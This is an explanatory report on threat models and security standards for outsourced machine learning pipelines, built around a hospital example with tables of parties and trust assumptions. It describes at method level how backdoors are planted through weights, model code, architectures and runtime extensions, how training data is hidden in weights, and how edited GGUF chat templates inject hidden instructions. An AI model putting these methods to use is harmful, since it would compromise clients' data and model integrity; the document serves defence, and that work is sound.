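# Threat models and security standards for outsourced machine learning pipelines

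## Which parts of machine learning are outsourced, and to whom

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Making one takes a design, data and a great deal of computing, and the finished model then needs a machine on which to answer requests, a stage called inference. Few organisations that rely on such models do all of this themselves. A hospital may download a model from one company, pay another to adapt it and rent computers from a cloud firm to run it. The hospital is then the client, meaning the organisation that deploys the model and depends on it. A provider is any outside party that supplies a design, data, training, software, hardware or inference. The pipeline is the full sequence of steps from model design and data through training and conversion to inference.

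Outsourcing parts of machine learning is fairly new. According to *AI Supply Chains* (2025), single organisations, often single researchers, used to build entire predictive models themselves, with few exceptions. General-purpose models then offered performance that had been too expensive for most organisations to reach alone, and organisations accepted dependence on suppliers to get it.

Some of the best recent figures come from a survey of 196 British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The overall share was a third in the previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence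 in UK financial services* (2024). The regulators cautioned that the respondents and scope differ between editions, so the 39% figure is more reliable than the apparent increase. Finance is closely supervised, and the share may differ in other sectors.

Suppose a hospital group wants software that turns the transcript of a doctor's visit into a short summary for the patient's file. *AI Supply Chains* uses a similar tool to illustrate the usual process, in which a base model is trained on a large dataset and then adapted with hospital data into a specialised product.

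### Design and base model

The group's engineers need an architecture (the plan of the network's layers and connections), code libraries to run it and, nearly always, a base model that somebody has already trained. Base models with the same architecture differ in their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour. A toy model that estimates house prices might have two weights, one that multiplies the floor area and one that multiplies the building's age. A language model can have billions, and an engineer can learn very little about what the model will do by reading them.

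Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, is the usual place to find a base model with downloadable weights. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, counted 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models there between June 2020 and August 2025. Downloads are only a proxy for use, as they acknowledge, but the figures show who supplies the models. Among the most downloaded models, companies accounted for 69% of downloads up to 2022 and 37% in 2025, while the share of individual users rose from 17% to 39%, so the provider at this stage may well be one person with no company behind them. The code is more uniform. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers about two million models on the site, found that the most common library is Hugging Face's own, transformers. A flaw in that library would affect a great many clients at once.

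Here the hospital group hands over at most its contact details and its agreement to a licence, and it receives a folder of weights, settings and sometimes code. It may learn little about where the weights came from. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data made up 79% of downloads up to 2022 but about 39% in 2025.

That matters because a model or its software could contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only when a trigger is present. In the hospital's case, the trigger might be an odd phrase in the transcript that causes the model to leave the patient's allergies out of the summary. Every transcript without the phrase would produce a good summary, so a test set that happened not to contain the phrase would not reveal the backdoor.

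### Data

The group has thousands of old transcripts but no example summaries, so it hires an annotation company. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives Scale AI and Mercor as examples of firms that source and supply training data. The group sends the annotation company its transcripts and written instructions on what a good summary contains, and the company returns each transcript paired with a summary that an annotator wrote.

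The annotators shape the model through their work, even though they never handle it directly. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes data providers as having significant indirect influence over later outcomes, whether or not they deal with the models that use their data. If the annotators routinely leave out allergies, through carelessness or on purpose, the model will probably learn to leave them out too.

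### Training and fine-tuning

Hospitals almost always fine-tune an existing language model rather than train one from scratch. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, which changes its weights. After training on several thousand of the annotators' pairs, a base model that writes passable general English will write in the form that the hospital's doctors expect.

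*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes fine-tuning as a division of work in which the provider supplies the base model and the computers, and the client supplies its own data and knowledge of its field. The paper's example is a pair of firms that fine-tune OpenAI's models on proprietary legal data. The client therefore hands over its data, often its most sensitive possession, before it has anything to inspect.

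If the base model's weights are downloadable, the trainer can return a new file of weights, which the client can store, copy and examine. If the base model is closed, the provider normally keeps the weights and gives the client only a name for calling its version over the network, so the client cannot run several checks that require the file.

### Conversion

A newly trained model is often too large or too slow for the machine that will run it. Somebody quantises it, storing each weight with less precision (for example, 4 bits instead of 16), and a compiler translates the result into instructions for a particular chip. *Learning From the Best* (2026) notes that quantised models are often smaller or faster than the originals, which may make them easier to deploy and share. The converter takes a file of weights and the name of the target chip, and returns a new file containing different numbers.

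Many clients never commission this step, which they tend to think of as packaging. Instead, they download a model that a stranger has already converted. Quantised models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025 in the sample that Longpre and colleagues annotated. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. A client may therefore be running an intermediary's version of a well-known developer's model without knowing it.

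The labels on such files are of limited help. Hugging Face had no single authoritative mark for quantised models, so *Learning From the Best* inferred which models were quantised from names and tags such as "gguf" and "4bit". Records of ancestry are also incomplete. *The ATOM Report* (2026) traces adapted models through a tag that records the parent model, but Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to work out derivations and other details because the site's own metadata often missed them. A tag does not establish provenance, which is a verifiable record of where a model, dataset or piece of software came from and what was done to it.

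### Inference

The hospital group can now run its summariser in two ways. It can rent machines from a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud and load its own weights onto them. The host then holds the weights and each day's transcripts, and sends back summaries. Or the group can use an API, a service that accepts requests over the network and returns the model's answers. It then hands over only the transcripts and never sees the weights or the machine.

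The market is concentrated, with the three largest cloud and computing providers holding 79% of the relationships that firms reported in the British survey, according to DIGIT. The Treasury has designated four companies as critical third parties, which brings them under direct oversight by the financial regulators. However, Wraight (2026) notes in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that the regulated firms remain responsible for their own due diligence and contingency plans. Firms may not always know what they are assessing. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members discussed how little control firms may have over vendors' updates and changes, which often arrive at short notice. A vendor could, for example, replace the model behind the hospital's summariser a month after it passed the hospital's tests.

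The five hand-overs can involve fewer than five companies. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model provider and the operator of a chatbot. The client also doesn't have a contract with every company involved. Every cloud host depends on the makers of its chips and of the equipment used to produce them, and the hospital will never negotiate with any of these companies.

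### What the client protects and what it takes on trust

Security engineers sort the harms into breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services* (Luqman, Mahesh and Chattopadhyay, 2024) applies these categories to hosted models. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information, so an annotator who keeps copies of transcripts breaches it. Integrity means that nobody can alter data or a system without authorisation and go undetected. Someone who secretly adds a backdoor to the weights after training breaches integrity. Availability means that the service works when people need it, so an outage at the host breaches it. Cryptography cannot guarantee availability, so operators rely on backups and spare capacity.

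Cryptographic hashes and digital signatures are the two standard tools for checking integrity. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short checksum of fixed length, and any change to the file produces, for practical purposes, a different checksum. If the developer of the base model publishes the hash of its weights, the hospital can compare it with the hash of the file it downloaded. To also show who supplied the file, the provider can sign it with a private key that only the provider holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that this provider signed this exact file. If an employee of the cloud host later swaps the weights, the signature no longer matches.

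Both tools check whether the file that arrived is the one the provider meant to send. They don't detect problems in the provider's own file, so if a trainer plants a backdoor and then signs the weights, the signature is still valid. Converting a model, for example by quantising it, produces a file with a new hash, which the original developer's signature does not cover. Unless the hospital converts the model itself, or can repeat the conversion and get the same file, it has to trust the converter's account of what was done to the model.

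A client that takes someone's word in this way is making a trust assumption, which is a claim about a party or component that the client relies on without checking. One example is "The annotation company deletes our transcripts after ninety days", if nobody verifies it. The British survey suggests that clients rely heavily on such assumptions. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, against 77% for systems they had built themselves, and Wraight reports that 81% relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements. A contract may let the client recover its losses after a breach, but it does not help the client detect one.

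The trusted computing base is the set of components that a client has no choice but to trust, because the failure or dishonesty of any one of them would break a given security property. Its membership depends on the property, so a client can't determine whether a provider is "trusted" without specifying for what. For example, if the property is that nobody outside the hospital reads today's transcripts, and the model runs on an ordinary rented machine, the trusted computing base includes the host's operating system, its administrators and the software that serves the model. It excludes the company that annotated last year's transcripts. If the property is instead that no summary deliberately omits an allergy, the annotators are included, along with the base model's developer, the trainer, the converter and the compiler.

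### The gap that Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson described

Concern about these hand-overs predates the current market. In *Green Lighting ML*, Gupta and Galinkin (2020) observed that the engineers who deploy a model often do not know its details, and so do not know its weaknesses. These engineers focused on keeping the service running and were often unfamiliar with threats specific to machine learning. Gupta and Galinkin cited a survey by Microsoft researchers in which 22 of 28 companies did nothing to secure their machine learning systems. Their main concern was the gap between the people who build models and the people who deploy them. With outsourcing, these two groups also work for different companies, often in different countries.

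*Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) is mostly an experiment on tampered random number generators, but its discussion covers the wider pipeline. Dahiya and colleagues wrote that firms outsource parts of the pipeline during design, training and inference, and that industry protocols trust the underlying software and hardware "without a clear threat model". A threat model is a written statement of what is protected, who might attack it, what those attackers can do, and what is left out. They also wrote that no standard guide to secure deployment existed, although other researchers had already shown attacks through compilers, hardware platforms, model architectures and the choice of number format.

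Three security researchers made this judgement in a few sentences, without surveying the standards of the day, and their own experiment concerns only one component. Their complaint is still precise enough to test. Standards bodies and government agencies have published a good deal of guidance since 2023, and the question from here on is whether it fills the gap. Some buyers evidently still saw a gap in February 2026. According to the Bank of England's *summary of ai roundtables feb 2026* (2026), several participants noted that the Bank could explore bringing financial and technology firms together to agree minimum standards for third-party AI providers. Some expected the market to produce such standards in time, but at a cost to firms in the meantime.

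## Writing a threat model for an outsourced pipeline

A threat model for an outsourced pipeline is mostly a table with one row for each outside party, which a client can draw up before signing any contract. For example, a hospital might want software to flag chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist looks at those first. The hospital downloads an image model from a model-sharing site and pays a contractor to fine-tune it on the hospital's scans, which its own radiologists label. It rents servers with GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that run most machine learning) to run the fine-tuned model.

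### The steps

The hospital begins by listing its assets and the property each one needs, because a goal like "protect the model" is too vague to test. The training scans need confidentiality. Their labels need integrity, since the model learns wrong answers from wrong labels. The fine-tuned weights need both, because someone who alters them can change which patients the radiologist sees first, and someone who copies them may be able to recover scans from them. The flags need integrity and availability. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and its partner agencies in several countries list the components of an AI supply chain as training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services, and the hospital can compare its list with theirs.

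The hospital next lists the parties, including those with whom it has no contract. It will think of the contractor and the host at once, but is more likely to forget the publisher of the base model, the maintainers of the code libraries and the host's other customers, who may share the host's hardware. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Microsoft's guidance for security reviews, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) tell reviewers to identify every third-party dependency, including data providers. For each, they ask, "Why are you using them and how do you verify their trustworthiness?"

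The hospital then marks each party as honest, curious, malicious or compromised. An honest party does what it agreed to do. A curious party also does the work correctly, but it reads and keeps whatever it handles. A malicious party may do anything its access allows, including lying about its work. A compromised party means well, but an outsider is using its passwords or machines. The hospital can mark the contractor malicious without accusing it of anything, because the label only means that the safeguards should hold even if the contractor turns out to be dishonest. A malicious contractor and a compromised one have the same powers, but they call for different remedies, since a penalty clause may deter a dishonest contractor but not a thief who has stolen the contractor's password.

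For each party, the hospital lists the stages that the party can read or change, and what it knows. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes knowledge, which covers what an attacker can see, from capability, which covers what it can alter. The publisher of the base model can alter the weights the hospital starts from but never sees a scan. The host sees every scan the hospital sends for analysis but had no part in training.

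Researchers often abbreviate all this to "white-box" (the attacker knows the inside of the model) and "black-box" (the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs). A security requirement shouldn't rely on either term, because papers use them inconsistently. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) collects examples. Co and colleagues give their white-box attacker the training data, while Shan and colleagues withhold it. It is safer to state what the attacker knows, for example "knows the architecture and weights, has not seen the scans".

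Then the hospital lists what it can check for itself. A check is worth little if the party being checked can fake the result, so the contractor's own report that the model is 95% accurate is a trust assumption. The hospital can check accuracy itself by testing the model on scans that the contractor has never seen, although this measures accuracy only on scans like those in the test.

Finally, the hospital writes down what it has left out, and a named person accepts each omission. Without this record, nobody can later distinguish a risk the hospital accepted from one it overlooked. The person should have authority over the consequences. For example, an IT manager can accept the risk of a slow server, but the medical director should decide whether to accept a risk to patients.

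### How the cases multiply

Khalid, Hanif and colleagues (2018), in *Security for Machine Learning-based Systems*, name four actors: cloud platforms, providers of intellectual property (such as datasets and base models), manufacturers and users. They write that there can be 15 threat models, depending on which actors are trustworthy. They don't show the calculation, but they probably assume that the client either trusts or distrusts each actor. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, minus the one in which the client trusts everybody and there is no attacker. Their remark that distrust of any one actor is enough for a potential threat model supports this reading.

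However, their own account of the cloud platform needs more than two values, because the platform's operator may be dishonest, or may be honest while another customer attacks through the platform. Counting these two possibilities separately gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 − 1 = 23 cases. With the four marks above, four parties give 4⁴ − 1 = 255 cases, and five give 1,023. None of these totals accounts for whether dishonest parties cooperate or act independently.

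Nobody has to write 255 threat models. A malicious contractor can do everything that a curious one can, so a technical safeguard that stops the malicious contractor also stops the curious one. A party that cannot reach an asset can be left out of the analysis of that asset. The combinations that still need attention are mostly those in which the check on one party depends on another party. For example, if the hospital tests the contractor's model on the rented servers, a host that cooperates with the contractor can run a clean model during the test and the contractor's tampered one afterwards. A test on the hospital's own computer does not depend on the host, but the hospital must still check whether the host later runs the file that passed.

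### Untrusted trainers and untrusted training code

"The contractor will train the model" can describe two arrangements. The hospital may send its scans to the contractor, which trains the model on its own machines, or the contractor may send a training program, which the hospital runs on a machine it controls.

*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) studies hostile training code under conditions that favour the client. The adversary supplies the code but cannot see the data, watch the training or communicate with the machine that runs it. After training, the client erases everything except the model, so information can leave only inside the model. The client accepts the model only if its accuracy on held-back data is high and not much lower than its accuracy on the training data, since a large gap suggests that the model has memorised its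 examples.

The code hid training data in the weights, for instance in their least significant digits, which hardly affect the model's answers. One text classifier leaked 70% of its 10,000 training documents to an adversary who held the weights, with no loss of accuracy. Even when the adversary could only submit inputs and see the resulting labels, a model that classified faces by gender leaked 17 complete training images, at one bit per query. The client's two accuracy checks missed the leak because the models did their official task about as well as normal ones. A large model with 100 million weights can hold 12.5 megabytes of hidden data at one bit per weight.

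Cutting the network connection doesn't solve the problem either. Algorithmia, a marketplace where customers ran other people's algorithms on their own data, advised customers worried about leaks to use only programs without internet access. Song and colleagues already assumed this restriction in their threat model.

| | Untrusted trainer | Untrusted code on a trusted platform |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the training data | Yes, all of it | No |
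| Sees the training run | Yes | No |
| Can shape the weights | Yes | Yes, through the code |
| Route by which data leaks | Any copy of the files | The finished model only |
| What the client controls | What it hands over, and whether it accepts the result | The code, the machine, the network and who receives the model |

An untrusted trainer already has the scans, so nothing the hospital does to the finished model can restore their confidentiality. If the code is untrusted instead, its author learns nothing about the scans without obtaining the weights or querying the model, and the hospital can prevent both. The two cases are more similar for integrity, because a hostile trainer and hostile code can each plant a backdoor.

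### What the published vocabularies leave out

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides the most precise terms for what an attacker can do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes this taxonomy as AI 100-2 E2025. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the attack, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For models that predict or classify, it lists six capabilities. An attacker may control the training data, the model, the test inputs or the source code, or may have query access. The sixth, "label limit", restricts the attacker's control over labels. The hospital's contractor controls the model, the source code, and the training data with its labels. Vassilev and colleagues note that source code control can lead to backdoors, particularly when a client outsources training to a more powerful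 organisation.

The taxonomy's list for generative models is shorter and covers training data, the model, queries, and resources such as web pages that the model reads while it runs. It omits source code, although a contractor who fine-tunes a language model controls the code just as fully as one who fine-tunes an image model. Two other exclusions matter more for outsourced work. The taxonomy leaves attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity, and its treatment of privacy focuses mainly on leaks after deployment. It therefore doesn't cover a contractor who copies the scans during training or a host's administrator who reads them from a server's memory.

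ATLAS starts from the attacker's steps. It is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. By February 2026 it had 84 entries under 16 tactics, according to Last Week in AI (2026). Its entry *AI Supply Chain Compromise* describes a way to "gain initial access to a system" through its hardware, data, software or model. MITRE also describes poisoned data and manipulated models as things that an intruder leaves behind to keep its access. This approach suits a supplier that an outsider has compromised, but it fits a dishonest contractor awkwardly, because the contractor has access from the first day.

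MITRE's *Data* comes closer to outsourced work, since it covers tampering with the labels that a hired labelling service produces. MITRE's *Hardware* consists of two general sentences about disrupted hardware supply chains and specialised chips, and does not cover renting a machine from someone who can read its memory. MITRE (2026) reported that the first scenarios in its recent work on simulating attacks concerned prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. In prompt injection, an attacker inserts instructions into the text that a model reads, which requires no access to a supplier.

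Of the three, the Microsoft guidance deals most directly with outsourcing. Marshall and colleagues list eleven threats, including providers who recover a client's training data, tampering with publicly shared models, and outsourced training that returns a backdoored model. One of their precautions against a backdoored model is to train all sensitive models in-house, which is sound advice but doesn't help a client that has already decided to outsource. The list omits model substitution, in which a host serves a different or degraded model instead of the one the client is paying for.

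Their entry on recovered training data also shows what can go wrong when a threat model doesn't separate hostile trainers from hostile code. It describes a provider who supplies a backdoored algorithm and reconstructs faces and texts from the model alone, which matches the setting of Song and colleagues. As a remedy, it suggests homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it. This would hide the scans from whoever runs the machine, but hostile code could still write them into the weights, which the client would then decrypt and perhaps publish.

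The hospital can use Microsoft's questions to identify the parties, NIST's attacker capabilities to describe what each party can change, and ATLAS to describe how outsiders compromise suppliers. It has to decide for itself which risks to accept. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly make no recommendations on how much risk an organisation should tolerate, because that depends heavily on the application.

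### How much access real attackers have

Some researchers would object that marking a contractor as malicious, with full knowledge of the model, prepares the hospital for an attacker found mainly in academic papers. Many published attacks compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the model's answer, and this requires the weights or a good substitute for them. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms, and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients. They also studied some 9,000 phishing pages that a security company's detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In the few others they examined closely, they found tricks that have been known for decades.

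They also criticise how researchers measure effort. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human labour. The usual measure is the number of queries an attack needs, which can mislead. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first.

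Grosse and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI what third parties could access in their systems. Only 6.6% said the training data was accessible, and 7.7% said the model was. In 4.1% of cases, an attacker could have both accessed the model and submitted inputs to it. Of 16 papers on poisoning (the corruption of training data) in an earlier review, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data, yet fewer than 10.7% of respondents drew that share of their data from public sources. Grosse and colleagues concluded that research is often "too generous" to the attacker, though for each of the six attacks they studied, they found some real systems that met its assumptions.

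Later work extends the criticism to particular applications. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that real attackers of network intrusion detectors can neither access the model's gradients nor query it. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested attacks on commercial image services and found the attacks less effective than published success rates of over 95% suggest.

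These findings mostly concern outsiders, but a provider has inside access. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that their survey gives only a first view of vulnerabilities through public access, and that the real threat may be larger. The hospital gives its contractor the scans and the weights, so the threat model can take that access as given. In the same survey, 48.1% of respondents said that they fine-tune models from third parties, which means someone else had full control of the weights before they started their own work.

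Outsiders have also gained such access through suppliers. MITRE's *AI Software* describes attackers who alter legitimate packages or publish malicious ones under names that developers expect to be genuine. It cites PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building models, in connection with the second method. According to Last Week in AI, attackers compromised two versions of PyTorch Lightning, a library for organising training, on 30 April 2026. Code in such a library runs beside the data and the weights, so whoever wrote it is at least as well placed as the adversary of Song and colleagues, and better placed if the machine has an internet connection.

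These incidents show that attackers can get into training software, but the critics are still right about technique, because an attacker in that position may well prefer stealing passwords to hiding documents in a model's weights. Apruzzese and colleagues allow that some real attackers may compute gradients, although they cannot yet prove it, and they encourage forensic research on such attacks. The hospital should therefore assume that the provider has access and rank the threats by how much effort each would take. A dishonest contractor who holds the scans will copy the files. Hiding them in the weights becomes worthwhile only after the hospital has moved training to its own machines and the contractor can no longer copy the files directly.

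### The hospital's threat model

In this version, the contractor trains on its own machines and returns a file of weights, which the hospital loads onto the rented servers.

| Party and mark | Property at risk | Can read or change | Knows | Hospital can check | Hospital takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor: malicious | Confidentiality of training scans; integrity of weights | Reads and changes scans, labels, training code and weights | Everything about the training, but not the scans held back for testing | Accuracy on held-back scans, tested on its own computer | The contractor deletes the scans; the weights contain no backdoor |
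| Publisher of base model: malicious | Integrity of weights | Changes the starting weights and any code supplied with them | The original model, but not the scans | Hash and signature of the download; contents of any code | No backdoor survives the fine-tuning |
| Library maintainers: compromised by a third party | Integrity of weights and flags; confidentiality of scans | Change code that runs during training and inference | The public code, and whatever that code can reach | Hashes of its own copies; outgoing connections from its servers | The contractor checks its copies too; the official releases are clean |
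| GPU host: curious | Confidentiality of daily scans and weights | Reads both, changes neither | The model, the scans and when the hospital uses them | Very little, since copying leaves no mark on the results | Staff do not look at or keep the scans |
| Host's other customers: malicious | Confidentiality of daily scans and weights | Read whatever leaks through shared hardware | Little about the hospital | Whether its contract gives it whole machines | The host keeps its customers apart |

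The host's mark is the most debatable, because a host could swap the model or alter the flags, and by marking it curious the hospital assumes that it won't. The hospital might argue that a large cloud company has much to lose and little to gain from altering a hospital's X-ray results. But that argument covers only the company's own motives, not an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account, so the hospital has to record that case among its omissions.

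| Left out | Reason | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|
| The host, or an intruder using its access, changes the model or the flags | The chosen servers offer no attestation (a signed statement by hardware about which software it is running); staff send known test scans each week, which would catch only crude changes | Medical director |
| Hidden faults in the chips | The hospital has no means of inspecting them | Chief information officer |
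| A radiologist mislabels scans on purpose | A second radiologist reviews a sample of the labels | Head of radiology |
| The host suffers an outage | Radiologists read the scans in order of arrival, as they did before | Medical director |

The hospital can draw its requirements and contract terms from the entries under "takes on trust". It can remove some of these entries by changing the arrangement. If it runs the contractor's training code on its own isolated machine, the contractor never receives the scans, and the hospital no longer has to trust it to delete them. The contractor's row then needs a new entry, because scans may now leave the building in the weights. To prevent this, the hospital would have to withhold the weights from the contractor and refuse it any account on the finished system, even for maintenance.

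## Accepting a model design, base model and code from outside

In its threat model, the hospital treats the publisher of the base model as malicious and the maintainers of the code libraries as compromised. A single download exposes it to both. The download has four parts: the file of weights, the publisher's code for running them, the architecture, and the packages (ready-made software libraries) that the rest depend on. The hospital should accept or refuse each part separately, because checking one reveals little about the others. A virus scan of the weights, for example, won't find a fault in the architecture.

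### Model files that run code when they load

People used to share PyTorch models mostly as pickle files. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and a pickle file is in effect a program for rebuilding them. That program can call functions, so whoever writes the file can make the hospital's computer run commands as soon as an engineer loads the model, before anyone has tested it. In 2024, the software security company JFrog reported finding malicious pickle files on a public model hub.

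Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to remove this risk. The format has no instruction for calling a function. Each file begins with a header that lists every block of weights by name, number format, shape and position. For example, an entry might list "layer1.weight" as 768 × 768 numbers of 16 bits each, filling the first 1,179,648 bytes after the header. The rest of the file is the numbers, which the loader copies into memory.

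The protection covers only opening the weights. Any Python files in the same folder can still run, and the format doesn't affect how the model behaves afterwards. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) point out in *Model-as-a-Trojan* that a model can be safe to load and still malicious to run.

Some models still come only as pickle files. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has loaded these files by default in a restricted mode that refuses any function not on an approved list. In April 2025, its maintainers disclosed that in older versions a crafted file could run code even in this mode, so the hospital shouldn't rely on the restriction alone. The hospital can load the file once on a spare machine with no data or network connection, save the weights as safetensors, and wipe the machine.

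A model file that contains no program can still carry harmful instructions. GGUF, a common format for quantised language models, can store a chat template alongside the weights. Software uses the template to turn a conversation into the model's input, so someone who edits it can add instructions that the user never sees. War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security policy, describes such an attack, which the company Pillar Security disclosed in July 2025. The magazine puts the number of affected model files at 1.5 million, presumably counting files that could carry hidden instructions rather than files that did. Hugging Face declined to treat the problem as a security issue, so checking the template is left to the client. The template is ordinary text, so an engineer can read it and compare it with the original developer's.

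### Code shipped with the model

Many publishers supply Python files that define how their model computes an answer. The client's software runs these files whenever it uses the model, including at every step of fine-tuning. Li, Zhou and colleagues showed in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (April 2026) that a backdoor in these files is enough to expose secrets in the client's data.

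This attacker has less control than the one in Song and colleagues' study, who wrote the whole training program. Here the client writes its own training scripts, prepares its own data and trains on a machine with no network connection. The attacker supplies only the model's code and later sends ordinary queries to the finished system. During fine-tuning, the code detects text in the format of a secret, such as a password or a phone number, and makes the model memorise it. The attacker can later retrieve the secret with a query and confirm that it is genuine rather than made up.

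Li and colleagues tested this on writing code, summarising text, and answering medical questions, for which they used 12,000 examples. In their default setting, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, the attacker recovered over 98% of the targeted secrets character for character. The models did their official tasks almost as well as usual. The training log showed little sign of the attack, because the code left its extra training out of the reported error. An audit of the code, a content filter and a detector of unusual text also missed the attack.

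The result applies to secrets whose format the attacker can anticipate, such as a phone number in a doctor's transcript. A diagnosis in free text mostly has no recognisable format. Removing secrets from the data beforehand would help, though it usually misses some. Li and colleagues cite Canadian regulators who found sensitive information in conversations used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite filtering and human review.

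The hospital's best defence is to refuse the code and run the weights with an implementation from a widely used library. This isn't always possible. Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face require the publisher's code, and they cite a larger study that counted over 45,000 repositories across five platforms with code that runs automatically. None of the platforms isolates that code from the rest of the user's machine. Isolation wouldn't have stopped this attack, because the secrets leave inside the model. If the hospital has to use such code, it should have somebody read all of it, and it should treat the fine-tuned model as though it contained the training data.

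### Backdoors in the architecture

Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2023) that a backdoor can survive retraining from random weights. A client that distrusts a publisher's weights may therefore still be exposed if it discards them but retrains the same model design.

In one attack, the attacker controls only the model's architecture. The attacker adds a path from the input image to a point near the output, made of common operations that have no learned weights. The path produces almost nothing for an ordinary image, but a particular checkerboard pattern makes it produce a large signal that disrupts the model's answer. Training can't overwrite the path because it has no weights to change. The path also has little effect on clean data, so training is unlikely to compensate for it and accuracy tests on clean data miss it.

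The original design worked for one pattern. In *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (2024), Langford, Shumailov and colleagues extended the method to any pattern an attacker chooses and described 12 types of architectural backdoor. They also asked machine learning developers to look for suspicious components in model definitions. The developers recognised the backdoor in 37% of cases and preferred the backdoored design in 33%. Language models did better, so a client could reasonably use one as an extra reviewer.

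Later work turned from backdoors that cause wrong answers to ones that leak data. A host often processes several users' requests together in a batch to save time. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025), Küchler, Petrov and colleagues designed architectures that copy information from one user's request into another user's answer. If the hospital shared a batch with strangers, those strangers could receive details of its patients. Küchler and colleagues also offer one of the few checks in this area that gives a definite result, a program that traces how data flows through the architecture and proves that requests in a batch can't affect each other.

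For the X-ray model, the hospital can avoid most of this by choosing a well-known architecture and building it from a standard library. The weights should still load, because a path without weights adds nothing to the weights file, and the rebuilt model won't contain that path. Some formats, such as ONNX, store the architecture in the model file, so the hospital has to compare the stored design with a reference copy, operation by operation. A contractor's novel design has no reference copy, but the hospital can ask for a written reason for every connection that bypasses the learned layers, though many legitimate designs have such connections too.

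### Packages and runtime extensions

On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that lets a program call many companies' language models through one interface. Datadog Security Labs noted that these were releases of the real package, not a lookalike. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company behind LiteLLM, wrote in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that the first went up at 10:39 UTC. PyPI, the public index most Python developers install packages from, quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes, and they were gone by 16:00 UTC.

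The malware ran on installation, collected credentials and files, and sent them to a remote server, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Developers and their automated systems downloaded a compromised version more than 40,000 times, according to InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026). LiteLLM normally has about 3 million downloads a day, or about 83,000 in 40 minutes. If these figures are right, roughly half of the downloads in that period were of older, clean versions.

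The attacker had obtained an access token that leaked through Trivy, a tool that searches software for known weaknesses. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the project used Trivy for its own security scanning, which is apparently how its developers lost control of their releases. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and its packages, were not affected because the image specified exact package versions. Datadog Security Labs advised anyone who had installed the bad versions to assume that all credentials on the machine were exposed. For the hospital, these could include the password to the store of patient scans.

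A malicious package can carry out subtler attacks than password theft from inside the training process. Runtimes, the programs that execute a model on a particular chip, accept extensions from outsiders because no runtime supports every chip. These extensions work directly on the model's numbers in memory for speed. In *(A)iSpy* (July 2026), Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues built a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, a widely used runtime. Their attacker controls the extension and can add a few altered images to the training data, but never touches the client's scripts or machines.

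Ordinary poisoning attacks of this type need the attacker to alter perhaps 5–10% of the training data. With the extension installed, one altered image planted a backdoor that worked over 97% of the time on three standard image datasets, because the extension detected the image and repeatedly strengthened its effect. In another experiment, the extension recorded the client's training settings, which can take weeks of computing to find, and hid them in the finished model. An accomplice recovered them without error in all 19 configurations.

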